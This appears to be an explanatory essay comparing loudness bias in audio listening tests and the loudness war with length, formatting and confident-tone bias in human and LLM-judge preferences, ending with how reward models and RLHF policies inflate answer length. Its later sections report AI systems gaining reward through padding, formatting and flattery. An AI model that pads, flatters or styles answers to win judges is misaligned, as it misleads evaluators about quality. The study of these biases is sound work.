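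An earlier convention paper by the same researchers had emphasised the differences, concluding that changes in procedure changed the assessments. The two conclusions are compatible because, in the 2013 results, procedure had a statistically significant effect on the loudspeakers' ratings but accounted for only about 7% as much variation as the loudspeakers themselves. Procedure therefore mattered little for finding the worst loudspeaker and more for ranking those with similar ratings.

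Only a comparison of the second and third sessions isolates the effect of letting listeners set the level, because the first session also used shorter excerpts and a different way of listening. The third session took about three minutes longer than the second on average, but the difference was not significant, so extra listening time probably doesn't explain the finer distinctions. Hearing each loudspeaker at several volumes might have helped listeners make them.

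These results don't show that matching is unnecessary. Even in the third session, the listeners' average settings were about the same for every loudspeaker. No session presented the loudspeakers at fixed, unequal levels, which is what matching is meant to prevent.

### Level roving

Experimenters can also vary the level at random, which is called level roving. The items may still differ in loudness on any one trial, but the difference doesn't depend on which item is which, so listeners can't use level to identify them.

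In *Loudness Assessment of Music and Speech*, Skovenborg, Quesnel and Nielsen (2004) had eight expert listeners match the loudness of pairs drawn from 147 sounds. They first equalised the sounds roughly by meter, then shifted the adjustable sound in each pair by a random amount between −6 and +6 dB, a technique called roving. Without roving, listeners would have had to turn down a sound that the meter had left too loud every time it was the adjustable one, and this regularity could have biased their settings. The volume knob had no end stops and no indication of its neutral position, so listeners had to rely on what they heard.

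Roving can serve the same purpose in a preference test. Suppose item A scores 0.4 higher than item B in the Bradley–Terry model, and each is equally likely to be played 6 dB louder than the other. At the speech audit's rate, the extra loudness adds 0.45 to an item's score. A then wins 70.1% of votes when it is louder and 48.8% when it is quieter. The average is 59.4%, close to the 59.9% that A would win at equal loudness. As with order effects, averaging the win rates pulls the result slightly toward 50%.

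Xu and colleagues showed that votes alone cannot separate quality from a surface effect when each item has a fixed amount of the surface property. Roving presents the same item at several levels. If the experimenter records each random shift, an analyst can estimate $\gamma$ from how the item's win rate changes with level, then calculate the result at equal loudness.

With roving, level still sways individual votes, so the test needs enough trials for the random differences to balance out. Matching removes most of that influence before anyone votes. An experimenter can also combine the two by matching the items first and then adding random shifts, so that listeners can no longer identify an item from any level error left by the meter.

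### Hidden references and anchors

Even a well-matched test is of little use if listeners can't hear the differences or don't pay attention. The ITU's methods check for this with a hidden reference, an unlabelled copy of the original recording.

In BS.1116, the listener hears the original, labelled A, and two versions labelled B and C, without knowing which is the original again and which is the processed version. The listener grades both B and C from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The experimenter subtracts the hidden original's grade from the processed version's. If the listener is guessing, the differences average about zero over many trials. If the listener hears the defects, the average is negative, and a statistical test shows whether it is far enough below zero to rule out luck. The ITU allows experimenters to exclude listeners for failing this test, but not for disagreeing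 with the majority.

MUSHRA adds anchors, which are deliberately degraded versions of the original. A filter removes everything above 3,500 Hz from the low anchor and everything above 7,000 Hz from the middle one. The rules exclude an assessor who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. If over a quarter of the assessors rate the middle anchor above 90 on one item, the filter may have done little audible damage to that recording, and the experimenter should not exclude anyone for their ratings of that item.

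Anchors also help interpret a test that finds no difference between systems. If listeners missed an anchor that experts can normally hear, the test may not have been sensitive enough. But neither standard anchor shows whether a test is sensitive to playback level, since both work by removing high frequencies.

These checks require an original recording to serve as the correct answer, and two different performances of a song, for example, have no such original. The ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) covers tests without a known reference or anchors. In such a test, an experimenter can still include some pairs in which both recordings are identical but one is played louder. If the order is random, a consistent preference for the louder copy directly measures the effect of level.

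## How competition on loudness changed recorded music

In a listening test, the experimenter controls the level of both items, but a record company controls only the level of its own releases. For decades, many companies tried to make theirs louder than everyone else's, a competition that became known as the loudness war. Digital recordings have a fixed maximum level, so beyond a certain point engineers could make a recording louder only by altering the music.

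Arguments about loudness are older than digital audio. *Imperfect Sound Forever* (Devine, 2013) traces them to the first decades of commercial sound recording, when audiences often chose loudness over faithful reproduction, partly because they wanted to dance and listen in groups.

### Raising the average level under a fixed ceiling

The maximum level in a standard digital recording is called full scale, written 0 dBFS. An engineer can turn a recording up until its highest peak reaches that level. Turning it up further cuts off the tops of the waves, which is called clipping and causes distortion. To make the recording any louder without clipping, the engineer has to bring the peaks closer to the average level.

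Dynamic range compression turns down whatever exceeds a chosen threshold. At a ratio of 1.8:1, a passage 9 dB above the threshold comes out 5 dB above it. A limiter is a compressor with a high ratio. At 10:1, the same passage comes out 0.9 dB above the threshold. The engineer then raises the whole recording until its peaks are back near the ceiling. This usually happens during mastering, the last step before release.

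The gap between the peak level and the average level is the crest factor. In this simplified example, a limiter lowers the peaks by 6 dB and leaves the average level unchanged:

| Stage | Peak level | Average level | Crest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 dBFS | −19 dBFS | 18 dB |
| After limiting | −7 dBFS | −19 dBFS | 12 dB |
| After raising everything by 6 dB | −1 dBFS | −13 dBFS | 12 dB |

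The last version has the same peak level as the original but plays 6 dB louder, the same difference that won 61% of votes in the speech audit. Its peaks are four times the average amplitude instead of eight, and turning the volume back down doesn't restore them.

*8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (Heydari, 2026) measured this change in three releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way". All three peak within 1 dB of full scale. The average level rose from −18.8 dBFS in a 1991 release to −13.2 in 2011 and −11.6 in 2021, while the crest factor fell from 17.8 dB to 12.9 and then 11.3. The 1991 version was made for audiophiles, so the comparison may exaggerate the change in ordinary releases.

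An article quoted in ArtsJournal's *Why Music Seems So Much Louder Today* cites scientific studies as evidence that hit records kept getting louder from about 1989 to around 2004, after which the increase seems to have slowed.

### A social dilemma, or a mistake about what sells

Devine describes the reasons musicians and audio professionals give for heavy compression. They believe louder music sounds better, and they worry that their recording will sound weak next to a louder one. They also know that people often listen in cars, pubs and other noisy places, where quiet passages can't be heard.

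In a 2010 conference paper, the audio engineer Earl Vickers analysed the loudness war as a social dilemma, a situation in which choices that benefit each participant leave everyone worse off. Suppose two producers each choose between a dynamic master and a loud one, with these hypothetical payoffs:

| | Other producer chooses dynamic | Other producer chooses loud |
|---|---|---|
| You choose dynamic | 3 | 1 |
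| You choose loud | 4 | 2 |

Loud is the better choice whatever the other producer does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other stays dynamic, and 2 instead of 1 if the other goes loud. Both therefore choose loud and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed dynamic. Chatbot leaderboards can create a similar incentive if longer answers win votes.

Vickers considered another explanation, that producers misjudged the payoffs. If a loud master doesn't attract more buyers, the 4 in the table might really be a 2, and the 2 might be a 0. Choosing loud would then be a mistake even for a producer who cared only about sales.

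The two explanations call for different remedies. In a true dilemma, a producer who knows all the facts still compresses, so a solution has to change the payoffs or bind everyone to a rule. If producers have misjudged the payoffs, good evidence about sales could be enough to change what they do.

### Whether louder albums sold better

*The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2011) identifies "the belief that louder recordings sell better" as the underlying cause of the competition on loudness. The paper presents evidence against a significant correlation between loudness and either sales ranking or listener preference.

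Sales rankings can't show whether compression affects sales. A correlation among albums that have already charted misses any effect compression had on getting them there. Comparing charting albums with all others confounds compression with genre, because pop albums are more likely to chart than classical ones and are usually much more compressed. Labels may also ask for louder masters of the albums they expect to sell.

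Even if listeners prefer louder sound, the effect on sales could be small. Ronan, Sazdov and Ward's *Loudness Normalisation* summarises Vickers's view that melody, lyrics, emotion and other musical content matter more than loudness when people decide what to buy. Maempel and Gawlik's radio experiment fits this view, since processing had little effect when the programmes also differed in content.

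### The same music with and without loudness matching

A louder master changes both the playback level and the music, and sales figures can't separate the two effects. Naomi Croghan, Kathryn Arehart and James Kates separated them in an experiment published in 2012. *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids* (Croghan, 2013) describes the experiment in full.

The researchers took unmastered 13-second clips of one rock song and one classical piece. They made six versions of each, one without limiting and five with progressively lower limiter thresholds, from −8 to −24 dBFS. The limiter automatically raised the level after reducing the peaks.

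Twenty-four people with normal hearing, 14 of them musicians, compared the versions in pairs over headphones. They heard every pair in both orders and said which version they preferred and whether the difference was slight, moderate or large. They also judged loudness, pleasantness and dynamic range. In one condition, the versions kept the loudness differences that limiting had produced, with average levels from about 54 to 70 dB. In the other, the researchers matched the versions for loudness. Playback averaged 65 dB in both conditions.

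| Music | Loudness | Mild limiting | Heavy limiting | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Unmatched | Preferred to none | No further gain | 0.47 |
| Classical | Unmatched | Preferred to none | Preference fell | 0.19 |
| Rock | Matched | Little effect | Preference fell | 0.56 |
| Classical | Matched | Little effect | Preference fell | 0.60 |

The effect sizes are partial eta squared, calculated here from Croghan's test statistics. They measure roughly how much of the variation in preference between versions was shared across listeners rather than due to individual taste. All four effects were statistically significant.

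The acoustic measurements help explain why listeners preferred mild limiting only when loudness was unmatched. The mildest setting raised the average level by 7.9 dB but hardly changed the crest factor. Listeners were therefore comparing almost the same recording at two volumes, and matching the loudness removed most of the difference.

As limiting got heavier, it changed the sound more, but each further increase added less loudness. For the rock clip, lowering the threshold from −12 to −24 dBFS raised the average level by only 3.8 dB. When loudness was unmatched, preference stopped rising at a threshold of about −12 dBFS, where the clip's average level was −9.2 dBFS. Five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011 averaged −7.2 dBFS. If the clip is typical, commercial releases had passed the point where more limiting increased preference, even in an unmatched comparison.

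Individual listeners differed widely from these averages. When loudness was unmatched, 14 of the 24 listeners preferred an intermediate amount of limiting on the rock clip, nine liked the clip more as limiting increased, and one preferred no limiting. On the classical clip, 16 preferred an intermediate amount, three liked it more as limiting increased, and five preferred none. This disagreement helps explain the small effect size for unmatched classical music. Neither musical training nor recording experience significantly predicted a listener's preference.

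Even in the matched condition, some of the dislike of heavy limiting may have been a preference for the version that still sounded louder. The researchers used a computer model of hearing to bring the versions' average loudness within one phon, a unit equal to 1 dB for a 1,000 Hz tone, but listeners still judged the heavily limited versions to be quieter. Limiting had removed their loudest moments. In the classical clip, the model's estimate of maximum loudness fell from 66 phons in the unprocessed version to 56 in the most heavily limited one.

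### What other matched tests found

In *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) tested commercial releases and found no significant preference for less compression. According to *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017), 22 music students compared 15 original recordings with more compressed remasters at matched loudness. They chose the original 54.4% of the time (p = 0.12). When they heard the same pair again, they changed their preference 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choices.

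The result doesn't rule out a modest preference for the originals. With 22 students and 15 pairs, the margin of error is at least 5 percentage points, so listeners might really choose them almost 60% of the time. The remasters probably also differed in equalisation and other processing, which could have hidden an effect of compression. Some students may also have known the songs and favoured the version they were used to.

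Campbell and colleagues avoided these problems by making their own versions of one unfamiliar recording, a 10-second excerpt of a pop band. They applied either compression at 1.8:1 or limiting at 10:1, in moderate or heavy amounts, at one of three stages: to each instrument or voice separately, to groups of them, or to the full mix. Including an unprocessed version, there were 13 in total. They matched all 13 in average level, and their LUFS readings were also nearly identical. Each of the 130 listeners compared one assigned version with all 13, including itself.

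Listeners chose heavy limiting of the full mix least often and heavy compression of the separate tracks most often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that processing the full mix causes more distortion, and that a loud drum hit, for example, can make the limiter turn down the singer too. When the engineer processes each track separately, the drums don't affect the voice.

The researchers also concluded that listeners prefer moderate compression to none, but their data don't clearly support this. Listeners chose the moderately compressed versions and the unprocessed version at rates that did not differ significantly from chance. The study used only one excerpt, so the ranking might change with other music.

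Even professionals sometimes struggle to hear heavy compression. In *The Perception of Hyper-Compression by Mastering Engineers*, 20 mastering engineers took an A/B/X test and on average gave the correct answer in 17 of 24 conditions.

The strongest evidence of harm is for heavy limiting of a finished mix, which listeners disliked in both Croghan's matched condition and Campbell's experiment. The evidence that ordinary commercial remastering makes music less enjoyable is weaker. But Ronan and colleagues describe experiments from 1986 in which listeners preferred compressed music only when there was background noise, so compression may improve music for someone listening in a car.

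### How normalisation removes the level advantage

Streaming services and broadcasters can remove the playback-level advantage of louder tracks through loudness normalisation, which matches loudness across a whole catalogue. The player turns each track up or down to meet a fixed target.

*Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues, 2024) lists recommended levels of −14 LUFS for Spotify and −16 LUFS for Apple Music. YouTube and Tidal also normalise loudness automatically (Schmahl, *Loudness War 2026*). European broadcasters aim for −23 LUFS and American television for −24 LUFS. Ronan and colleagues put the permitted deviation at 1 dB in Europe and 2 dB in the United States.

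Suppose a heavily limited master measures −8 LUFS and a more dynamic one measures −14 LUFS, and both peak at −1 dBFS. A service with a target of −14 LUFS turns the first down by 6 dB and leaves the second unchanged. The two now play equally loud, but the first peaks at −7 dBFS instead of −1, and its peaks are still flattened from the limiting.

Normalisation changes the payoffs in Vickers's dilemma, because choosing a loud master no longer makes a producer's track play louder. Producers still have other reasons to compress, such as making quiet passages audible in a car or creating a sound that fans of a genre expect.

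The listener's volume control may only partly offset the advantage of a louder track. Ronan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an increase of 2 or 3 dB took listeners out of their comfort zone and made them more likely to turn the sound down, whereas it took a decrease of 6 dB to make them adjust the volume. Without normalisation, a much louder track may therefore lose its advantage when the listener turns it down, but a slightly louder one can keep it.

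### Whether compression has fallen

Measurements up to 2026 show little sign that popular music has become quieter or less compressed. *Unpacking Musical Symbolism in Online Communities* (2025) reports an average loudness of −5.8 dB in a sample of hit songs from 2010 to 2020. The Mastering Show's *Are dynamics dead ?!* (2026) puts the average mainstream release at −8 LUFS or louder, with club music regularly reaching −6 or even −4. A track at −8 LUFS is 6 dB above Spotify's target.

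The 15 most-streamed songs on Spotify in 2025 measured between −6 and −7 LUFS in their loudest short passages and had a dynamic range of 5 to 6.5 dB, according to Mastering The Mix's *Mastering Trends for 2026*. iZotope's *A LUFS and tonal analysis of top-charting rock and alternative songs* lists a quieter hit, Billie Eilish's "Birds of a Feather", at −9.3 LUFS, which is still almost 5 dB above Spotify's loudness target.

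Less prominent musicians also exceed the targets. Mourgela and colleagues analysed about 150,000 masters that users, mostly amateurs, had uploaded to a free checking tool. About 79% were louder than Spotify's recommendation and 92% were louder than Apple Music's. More than half contained clipping. People who use such a tool may worry more about their masters than most, so these shares may not apply to amateur releases in general.

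There is some dispute about whether louder music is less dynamic, and Deruty argues in *'Dynamic Range' and the Loudness War* that it isn't. The answer depends partly on the timescale. A limiter can flatten drum hits that last a few milliseconds while leaving a large difference between a quiet verse and a loud chorus. The 15 most-streamed songs of 2025 still varied by 5 to 9 dB on a measure of these slower changes, so their low peak-to-average figures don't mean they stay at one volume throughout.

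Loud masters persist partly because normalisation doesn't apply everywhere. Production Expert reported in 2024 that some listeners switch it off, and that most web browser players, SoundCloud and Bandcamp don't use it. Heydari argues that this unreliability encourages engineers to make the file itself loud. A producer who expects tracks to be compared without normalisation, even occasionally, still has a reason to choose the louder master.

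Comparisons during production can also affect loudness. Katz (2015), in *Can We Stop the Loudness War in Streaming?*, points out that artists can play their own files next to streams on the same computer and don't want theirs to sound quieter than the loudest stream they hear. An artist who approves a master this way may choose a louder version over a quieter one even if the audience will hear both at the same level.

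A loudness limit on the delivered file leaves producers less room to compete. iZotope's *A LUFS and tonal analysis of the top-charting holiday songs in 2025* notes that mixes in Dolby Atmos, a surround-sound format, must not exceed −18 LUFS. Because peaks can still come near full scale, engineers have little reason to flatten them to gain loudness. Some songs therefore exist in two versions, a more dynamic Atmos mix and a more compressed stereo one.

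## How length and formatting affect judgments of text

A longer answer, like a louder recording, can win comparisons partly because of how it is presented. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models on people's votes between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but the model had also learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers used the votes to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length, it fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's lead over one of the same size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

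Length had this effect within a narrow range. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

Length mattered more in a test on news articles. People rated the first three sentences of an article above its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but those sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that at equal length the gap would shrink from 0.69 points to 0.14. They also read 20 cases in which people had strongly favoured the three sentences. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. Better coverage may therefore explain some of the gap that the adjustment attributed to length.

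### How often the longer answer wins

The newest large count of how often longer answers win uses votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) analyzed 155,577 votes on single-turn exchanges, excluding ties. The answer with fewer words won 40.1% of the time and the longer answer won almost 60%, with pairs of equal length making up the remainder. In the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to an advantage of about 0.4. That advantage combines any preference for length itself with whatever else made the longer answers better.

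The length gap between preferred and rejected answers varies between datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed an older set of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found an average difference of only about three words in HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's widely used set of human votes on chatbot replies.

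*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied preferences between answers to clinical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities.

### Why readers may favour length

The simplest reason people prefer longer answers is that they often contain more of what the reader wanted. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They scored a sample of the answers on nine qualities and tested which qualities predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, and a complete answer usually needs more words.

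Readers can also take length as a sign of effort. A person who writes three pages has probably spent more time on the question than one who writes three lines. Length is a much weaker sign of effort when a language model wrote the answer, because the model can produce another paragraph in seconds.

Checking an answer takes time, so readers may rely on its length and formatting instead. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal work. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents, but 4.7 minutes to score one document against a detailed list of criteria. The researchers suggest that comparisons may have been quicker partly because lawyers used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

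In a 1984 study of this kind of shortcut, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments had more influence on students when the proposal would not affect them, and the quality had more influence when it would. A paid annotator who will never use the answer may be more like the students whom the proposal would not affect.

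In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The study measured confidence rather than preference, but a reader who thinks an answer is more likely to be correct has a reason to choose it.

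### Making the weaker answer longer

Vote counts can't separate the effect of length from that of content when the better answer is usually longer. Yang and colleagues instructed a language model to write legal documents, each at one of three quality levels, and the higher-quality document was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time.

The researchers then reversed the length difference. For example, if the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, they generated a new version of the weaker one with about 1,800 words. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but chose it only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter.

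A simple model splits the excellent document's original lead into a part due to length, $L$, and a part due to everything else, $Q$. In percentage points, the two results are

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point lead is associated with length. Because there were only 12 lawyers, the 95% confidence interval for length's share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The model also assumes that the new version differs from the old one only in length. If the extra 800 words contain useful legal analysis, part of $L$ is a real improvement.

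In the original pairs, the size of the length difference seemed to matter little. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the two differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7% when they differed by at least 962. They may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was. If so, a surface term proportional to the number of extra words would describe their votes poorly.

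### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that length affects a judge mainly through the amount of information in a response. They write the quality that judge $e$ sees in response $z$ to request $x$ as

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the response and usually grows with length. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of the information in the response given the request. A response's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its quality is higher than its opponent's.

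To test the two parts, they had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions, then judge them against its ordinary answers. In one set of experiments, they varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers that were illogical, offensive or full of unrelated details also lost more often, while answers written to be logical won more often.

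In the other set, GPT-4 wrote concise and detailed versions without any instruction about desirability. Both GPT-4 and human judges preferred the detailed versions to the ordinary answers, and the ordinary answers to the concise versions. Humans chose the detailed version over the ordinary answer 61.6% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 65.8% of the time. Humans chose the concise version only 10.8% of the time, less often than GPT-4, which chose it 16.0% of the time.

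These experiments show that repetition alone doesn't explain GPT-4's preference for longer answers. They don't test the formula's assumption that desirability and information mass simply add up. Asking for a detailed answer may also change more than the amount of information, for example by prompting clearer explanations.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% on a test where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but it fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

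### How LLM judges respond to length

Early LLM judges differed greatly in how often they preferred padded answers. In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues lengthened list answers by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers to three creative writing requests. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers then compared LLM judges with people on the HH-RLHF data. The judges mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers' measure of bias, based on this difference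 in agreement, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero means the judge agreed with people equally often in both cases.

More recent judges still vary in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. On its scale, zero means no preference and a positive number means a preference for the longer answer.

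| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

The researchers also cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore favor complete answers without favoring padded ones.

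*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of the 21 judges it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every judge's length bias score was below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. The test used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring the effect of length, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

Longer answers still tend to do better with LLM judges. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. In simulated six-turn conversations, the difference was 3.00 places. The analysis controlled for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it, but not for content, so some of the longer answers may have ranked higher because they were better.

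Comparing an LLM judge's choices with human votes helps show how much of its preference people share. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 (59%) of 419 pairs on which it disagreed with people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as wordiness, while trying to keep everything else the same. The LLM judges' preferences differed most from people's when the rewritten answer was wordier or vaguer.

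Judges that listen to speech also favour longer replies. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs of spoken replies that had been rated as ties but whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. Every model significantly preferred the longer reply.

### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

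Formatting can affect votes even when the words stay the same. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that used a particular format and removed the formatting, producing 200 otherwise identical pairs for each format. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose it far more often.

The human win rates below are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' Arena data, because people didn't judge these pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each format appeared in the preferred and rejected answers. Bold text, for example, appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. The win rates apply when only one answer uses the format, and they assume that the two answers' formats are independent.

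| Format | Chosen by people (estimate) | Chosen by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 63% | 89.5% |
| List | 58% | 75.8% |
| Emoji | 54% | 86.8% |
| Link | 53% | 87.3% |

The estimate for lists is probably too low, because some prompts, such as requests for instructions, often produce a list in both answers. That leaves fewer pairs where only one answer has a list, so the preference in those pairs must be stronger to produce the same shares. In a different dataset, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

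The two columns also measure different things. The Arena answers differed in content as well as format, so people may have voted for better answers that happened to use bold text. GPT-4 Turbo was given the same content with and without the format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer bold text and lists, but that only GPT-4 prefers emojis and links.

The six other models that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the version with emojis between 15% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. Switching to another model can therefore reverse a formatting bias instead of removing it.

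Formatting can be useful. For example, a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. But Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text and similar styling led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content.

### Confident tone and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. People preferred the more assertive answers and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency.

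Tone is harder to correct for than length. Software can count words exactly, but an analyst who wants to know whether a confident answer deserved to win needs a reliable check of its facts. If the annotators who check the facts are swayed by confidence, the correction will be biased too.

Flattery seems to affect LLM judges more than people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to agree too much with the user, LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

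### When readers want more, and when they want less

Readers tend to want longer answers when a short one would leave out something they need. The questions in Jahan and colleagues' study often asked how or why something happens, and people favored more complete answers. Conciseness also had a moderate positive effect. The researchers measured it as the share of words that carry meaning, so an answer could be both long and concise.

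People may not want extra detail in the answer to a simple question. In an example from Hu and colleagues that asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred one about a third as long. People also rarely preferred the longer answer in the LLMBar pairs described earlier.

People can recognise when cutting text improves it, though perhaps less reliably than when adding text does. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries and had others compare the results with the originals. The second group preferred the edited summary 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter, though the longer edits may have been bigger improvements.

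The right length depends on the request, and Bu and colleagues (2025) build this idea into a reward model. The right length also depends on what annotators are told to value. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked annotators to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. A 200-token summary then had to accomplish more than a 100-token one to win, and length had no significant effect on the judgments.

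## How a small skew in the data becomes long answers

In a typical set of preference data, the longer answer wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. A model trained on those votes can end up writing answers twice as long as before. The skew can grow first in the reward model, which may rely on length more than the voters did, and then in the policy, which may write answers far longer than most of those in the data.

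### From votes to answers in three datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed this process in three settings. In each, they started with a small Llama model that had learned to imitate example answers, trained a reward model on preference data, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward.

The first dataset, WebGPT, contains human votes on answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers from the technical website Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, under instructions designed to make one of them worse, and no one voted on them.

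| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations compare eight answers that the model wrote to the same prompt. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance in its votes but the largest increase in length, so the imbalance alone doesn't predict how much longer the answers will get. The Stack answers couldn't get much longer because they started close to the limit on output length.

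The WebGPT reward model may have relied on length because it learned little else. It correctly predicted only 61.5% of preferences in held-out pairs, while always picking the longer answer would have been right about 56% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's accuracy was 80%.

### Why reward models pick up length

Length is much easier to detect than a factual error or a weak argument. To see what the reward models were learning, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the models' scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero. When it was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, and most of the mistakes with a large difference were on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer.

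Balancing the data did not always help. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whether the difference in length was small or large. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

The direction of the bias depends on what raters are asked to judge. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, and the scores of a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length. Reinforcement learning with that model did not make answers longer.

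### How the policy amplifies the skew

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the starting model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy under this formula is

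$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because $\beta$ is usually small, dividing by it turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

Suppose the starting model's answers average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 40 and a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose also that each extra token adds 0.005 to the reward, and that nothing else in the reward depends on length. Two random answers then differ by about 45 tokens on average, and a difference of that size gives the longer one a 55.6% chance of winning, close to the WebGPT figure. The best policy's average length rises by

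$$\frac{0.005 \times 40^2}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.04$, the standard value in Singhal's experiments, the average length rises by 200 tokens to 300. That is five standard deviations above the old average, and the starting model would almost never produce an answer that long. With $\beta = 0.12$, the average rises to only 167.

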